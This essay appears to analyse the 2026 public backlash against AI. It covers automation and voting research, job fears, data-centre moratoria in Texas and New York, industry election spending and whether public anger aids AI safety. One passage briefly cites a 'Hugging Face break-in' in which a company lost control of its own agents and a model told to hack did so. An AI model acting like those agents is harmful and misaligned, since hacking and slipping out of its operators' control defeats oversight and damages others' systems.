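In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns. Threshing grain by hand had been much of their winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out which parishes had the machines. About 26% of parishes with a machine had a riot, compared with about 14% of those without.

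Richer or larger parishes might have had both more machines and more unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which is unlikely to cause riots directly, to predict where farmers would buy the machines, and still found that the machines increased unrest. This makes the Swing riots the best historical evidence that labour-saving technology can cause unrest, although about three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot.

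Modern workers can respond to automation by voting. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compared American local job markets and found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 where companies had installed more industrial robots, even after allowing for competition from imports. It estimates that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the election, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. He won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small influences could also have decided them. Because the study compares places, it cannot show that the people who lost work were the ones who changed their votes.

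Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) dealt with that problem by studying individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots spread, and how vulnerable that job was to automation. Looking only at current jobs would have made a factory worker who lost his job and now drives a taxi seem safe from robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for views on immigration and culture.

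The link from lost work to political anger is therefore fairly strong, but it may not take the same form with AI. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI threatens graduates in office jobs, who may turn to different parties. A labourer in 1830 could also see the machine that had replaced him. Companies are now mostly not hiring people, rather than dismissing them, so those affected may not know whether AI is the reason. In KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Irene Chang, an engineering graduate, said she had sent about 450 applications and received no offers. She suspects AI is part of the reason but has no way to find out.

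### Fear before the layoffs

People can be angry about a job they expect to lose. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 16% of workers were extremely or very worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40% had at least some concern. Yet employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. In a 2026 survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent American graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, though most economists would be much less certain.

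The wider public is just as gloomy. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But people may want such rules because they fear fraud or accidents, so these polls can't show that worry about jobs is the reason.

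Experiments can test that more directly, with mixed results. In 2026, researchers at the universities of Munich and Vienna reported that British and American participants trusted democracy less after being led to expect that AI would replace workers. The participants also became less willing to take part in political decisions about AI, which looks more like resignation than anger. In earlier experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang persuaded American workers that automation threatened jobs, without changing their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

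Expected job loss is strongly linked to worry, but worry's link to political action is much weaker. However, an experiment that lasts a few minutes may not capture years of anxiety about a career, and a politician who tells worried voters whom to blame could turn their resignation into anger.

The November elections do not clearly show how angry people already are about AI. The Los Angeles Times gives the high cost of living as one reason for the Republicans' defeat, and hourly wages had grown by only 3% in a year, the smallest rise in almost six years.

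Anger at AI could grow even if AI does little further damage to employment. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects American job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, because of higher interest rates as well as AI. People who cannot find work then will not know whether interest rates or AI is responsible, and many people already believe that AI is taking jobs.

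## Does public anger help or hinder careful development?

Americans' direct votes on AI in November 2026 were about data centres, the buildings whose chips train and run the models. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and backed new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The measures dealt mainly with electricity, land, tax breaks and local consent, and hardly addressed what AI systems might do.

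In January, Amodei complained that the public backlash against AI could be a useful corrective but was poorly aimed. He gave data centres' water use as an example of a concern he thought unfounded. If he is right, voters could block many data centres without making AI any safer. But a safety law needs the votes of politicians whom the industry has spent heavily to win over, and those politicians fear the same voters.

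### What opponents of data centres want

By September, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new data centres, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. Denver's one-year pause came too late to stop a 180,000-square-foot building across the street from a park in one of the city's most polluted neighbourhoods, but it delayed two more on the same site.

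In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. The one-year ban covers sites that use at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 37,500 homes. Governor Kathy Hochul cited electricity bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

Texas changed course more sharply. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott called the state the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026, he ordered an audit of new data centres and stopped them from connecting to the state's main grid until the audit was complete. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026)). But the state's chief utility regulator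 had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Abbott also halted environmental permits on 21 September. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit an attempt to protect his election chances. She won, and permits resumed on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit's findings were due. By 28 November there was still no public sign that the grid pause had ended (National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*). Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a say for local communities. The governor can probably extend the pause alone, but the other two promises will probably need approval from the state Senate, which Republicans control (Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026)).

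The audit has more than 250 questions on subjects such as power, water, noise, financing and ownership. It applies in the same way to cryptocurrency mines, cloud storage sites and centres that train AI, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A developer could address all the published topics without mentioning what its customers' models can do.

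### Do the pauses make AI safer?

Local data center moratoria barely limit compute, so they do little to slow AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked them against individual projects and found that they were likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected in the United States in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) explains that a moratorium usually stops new applications but leaves existing approvals alone, and that many moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but they affect almost no projects. Some places also drop their moratoria. Hill County, Texas, did so after two weeks, when a developer sued it for $100 million.

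Losing 2.3 gigawatts out of 38 is a cut of about 6%. That would set American developers back by roughly nine days to two weeks, using the earlier arithmetic for cuts in computing power. The estimate leaves out the Texas permit halt, so the actual delay may be somewhat longer.

Even a longer delay would help only if somebody used the time to make AI safer, as in Gan's model, which a data-centre ban does not require. A developer short of chips might cut safety research before it cut the training of its next model. It might also build elsewhere. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, expects data centres to move to friendlier states, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warns that they could go overseas (Higgins, in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

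Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect data centres to the danger of AI. Their bill would stop work on new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes a law that safeguards the public. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders's office, says the law would have to ensure AI is "safe and effective". The halt would last until that law expressly ended it, according to the bill's text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

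This design is clever because companies that now lobby against safety laws would need one. But it would also give anyone who wants to stop AI altogether a reason to vote against every safety law, however good.

### How populists and safety advocates came together

Until the summer, people angry about data centres and people afraid of uncontrollable AI mostly belonged to different camps. In a September discussion on ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many on the left had distrusted safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies, and suspected that AI might be fake. She thinks Sanders did more than anyone to change their minds. Some safety researchers also worried that a mass movement would be destructive, or that the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson was a bad ally. By September, Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill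 everyone, had been on Carlson's show.

Sun believes the Hugging Face break-in brought the camps together because it had really happened. Editors who had dismissed earlier warnings as speculation or laboratory tricks could now report on a company that had lost control of its own agents. But Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, wasn't surprised that a model told to hack would hack, and he thought it was a very big jump from there to human extinction. He suspects the public joined the safety cause because of one frightening story. If so, people may lose interest when the story fades.

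Worries about jobs bring more people into the backlash, though unions disagree about data centres. New York's moratorium order provides for unions to have a role in negotiations over hiring and wages, but a building-trades union complained that the pause would destroy union jobs (King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

Members of this coalition agree that AI companies have too much power, but on little else. Sun doubts that ordinary people would have any opinion on embedded evaluators or the budget of the government's AI testers. Politicians are therefore free to decide what would satisfy voters, and blocking a building is easier to explain than reviewing a risk report. That freedom also gives safety advocates an opportunity, because a legislator who needs to do something about AI may welcome a bill that is already written.

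### The industry's money

Safety laws provoked a campaign against them before the public was especially angry. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, started in August 2025, before most of the local moratoria, so it was not a reaction to them. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law regulating frontier developers.

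Another network, Public First, supports stricter rules but also takes industry money. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that one Public First group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

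| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much. The victory also cost the winners donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

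Both networks then grew cautious. An Intercept analysis, described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. One late exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

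### What the midterms showed

Democrats who campaigned against data centres or technology companies won in some surprising places. Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown took back a Senate seat in Ohio. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First.

AI explains little of the national Democratic wave, which had many other causes, including the cost of living. Sun had predicted that nobody would treat AI as a top-five issue. A post-election poll cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) found that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The prediction and the poll could both be right, since voters can call AI a major factor and still rank five other issues above it.

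The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding only on data centres. Local campaigners say companies and their allies outspent them by roughly 100 to 1, but the companies' side still lost almost everywhere.

The results also damaged the argument that careful development would let China win. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, as saying that "beat China" had "not resonate[d] at all" where the party needed it. Politicians who want safety rules now have less reason to fear that argument at an election, though they may still believe it.

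Money still works well for blocking laws. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry needs only 41 senators to block it. But the politicians the industry helps don't always take its side. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

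### Party lines and violence

Sixty votes will require Republicans, so the Democrats' success both helps safety and puts it at risk. If campaigning against AI companies becomes associated with Democrats, Republicans may defend the companies out of party loyalty. There are early signs of this. Several Republicans backed by a Public First affiliate lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, while the Democrats the affiliate backed did better.

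Opposition to data centres has not split along party lines so far. Abbott is a Republican, and the conservative group Humans First held rallies against data centres across the country this autumn. John Hall, who runs a Texas environmental research centre, said he had never seen so much concern from both parties in more than four decades of work on such issues. A safety bill might attract some of the same Republicans if its sponsors presented it as protection from powerful companies.

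A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That month, someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Scripps News has reported arrests and threats in other local disputes. Such attacks are wrong, and they give companies a reason to shut out critics and keep more secrets. They are still very rare compared with the hundreds of pauses that people have won through councils and ballots.

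### What the new rules contain

The table compares the measures that followed the data-centre backlash with two earlier laws on frontier AI.

| Measure | What it mainly requires | Does it cover the AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas audit (2026) | Information on power, water, finance, ownership and effects on neighbours | No |
| New York order (2026) | A one-year pause, an environmental study and guidance on benefits for local people | No |
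| California's seven data-centre laws (2026) | Disclosure, environmental studies and protection of the grid | No |
| Local ballot measures (2026) | Power caps, often 25 megawatts, voter approval or a short pause | No |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Yes, but no compulsory outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Yes, but no compulsory outside audit |

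The two laws that deal with dangerous models came from legislators who had studied the subject before most of the public anger arose. That anger has mainly produced rules about data centres. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that California's new data-centre laws did not satisfy local councils, and several went on to propose or pass their own bans.

Some of these rules look hasty. National Law Review, in an article advising developers, reports that critics have questioned whether the 25-megawatt limit has any clear technical basis. Texas stopped issuing permits so that it could gather facts, then started again before publishing them. But nobody has yet passed a hasty law on AI models. Washington's main response to the Hugging Face break-in was the voluntary accord in September, which is too weak.

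Public anger may do more for safety by protecting existing laws. The two funding networks disagree about whether Congress should replace state AI laws with a single national system. Legislators who have just seen voters reject data centres will find it harder to cancel SB 53 as a favour to the companies behind them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending.

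### Who decides which concerns are real?

Amodei is right that a ban on data centres does little about biological weapons or loss of control, but he is less persuasive when he concludes from this that the concerns behind it are mistaken. Someone whose electricity bill has risen, or who lives across the road from a noisy data centre, has a real complaint even if AI never escapes human control. Amodei is also badly placed to judge which objections to data centres are valid, because he is chief executive of Anthropic, which needs enormous amounts of computing power.

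Capital B describes opposition to data centres as part of a long struggle over who gets the benefits of industry and who lives with its burdens. Data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and much of the present movement began in Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI site. These campaigners want a say in whether data centres are built at all, so evidence that the centres use less water than people think would not address their demand.

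Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), a libertarian critique, calls the fears about water and energy "disproven". That claim is hard to reconcile with developers' secrecy in Texas. The grid operator there asked developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their water and energy use, noise levels and locations, and only six said they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Companies could start to ease public worry about water by publishing their figures.

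Residents may be right to oppose a data centre in their town, and a town should be able to refuse one for almost any reason, as it can refuse a cement works. But that refusal is poor evidence about how Congress should test models, and safety advocates who use residents' anger to support their cause should admit that they are asking for something different from what the residents want.

### Would sharing the money calm people down?

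New York is trying a local version of profit sharing. Its order calls for guidance on community funds, paid for by data-centre companies, that could support childcare, schools or lower energy bills. If a 100-megawatt centre ran at 80% of capacity and paid $10 for each megawatt-hour it used, it would contribute about $7 million a year, or $1,400 for each household in a town of 5,000 households. That might well change some votes, though not those of people who wouldn't live beside a data centre for any amount of money.

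Payments from a national scheme would be harder to notice. Ten billion dollars a year in AI profits, shared equally, would come to about $75 per American household, too little for most people who had lost a career to feel compensated.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing existing staff, so a law against dismissals would mostly protect people who are not losing out yet. It might also make companies even more reluctant to hire. Subsidised first jobs, or the public jobs in care and education that Gene Sperling proposes, would fit the problem better. There seems to be no good test of whether any of these policies reduces anger at AI. The earlier survey experiments give some reason for doubt, since frightening people about automation did not make them want more welfare.

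### Would slower deployment help a rival?

Rules that protect jobs would mainly slow the use of AI, not necessarily its development. But if Jeffrey Ding is right that national strength depends on how widely a technology spreads, a country could have the best models and still lose ground to China because its offices and factories were not allowed to use them. China's government is already trying to spread AI through its economy. A law could, however, protect clerks' jobs and still let the armed forces and hospitals adopt AI as fast as they liked. The rules might do more harm indirectly, because developers with fewer paying customers would have less to spend on chips.

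A national halt to data centres would be far more serious than the local pauses. If the top American companies' computing power stopped growing while China's doubled every year, their 16-fold advantage would last four years. If China's grew fivefold a year, which export controls make unlikely, it would last about 21 months. Congress would therefore have some time to write the safety law that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill demands, but the lead would shrink during the debate.
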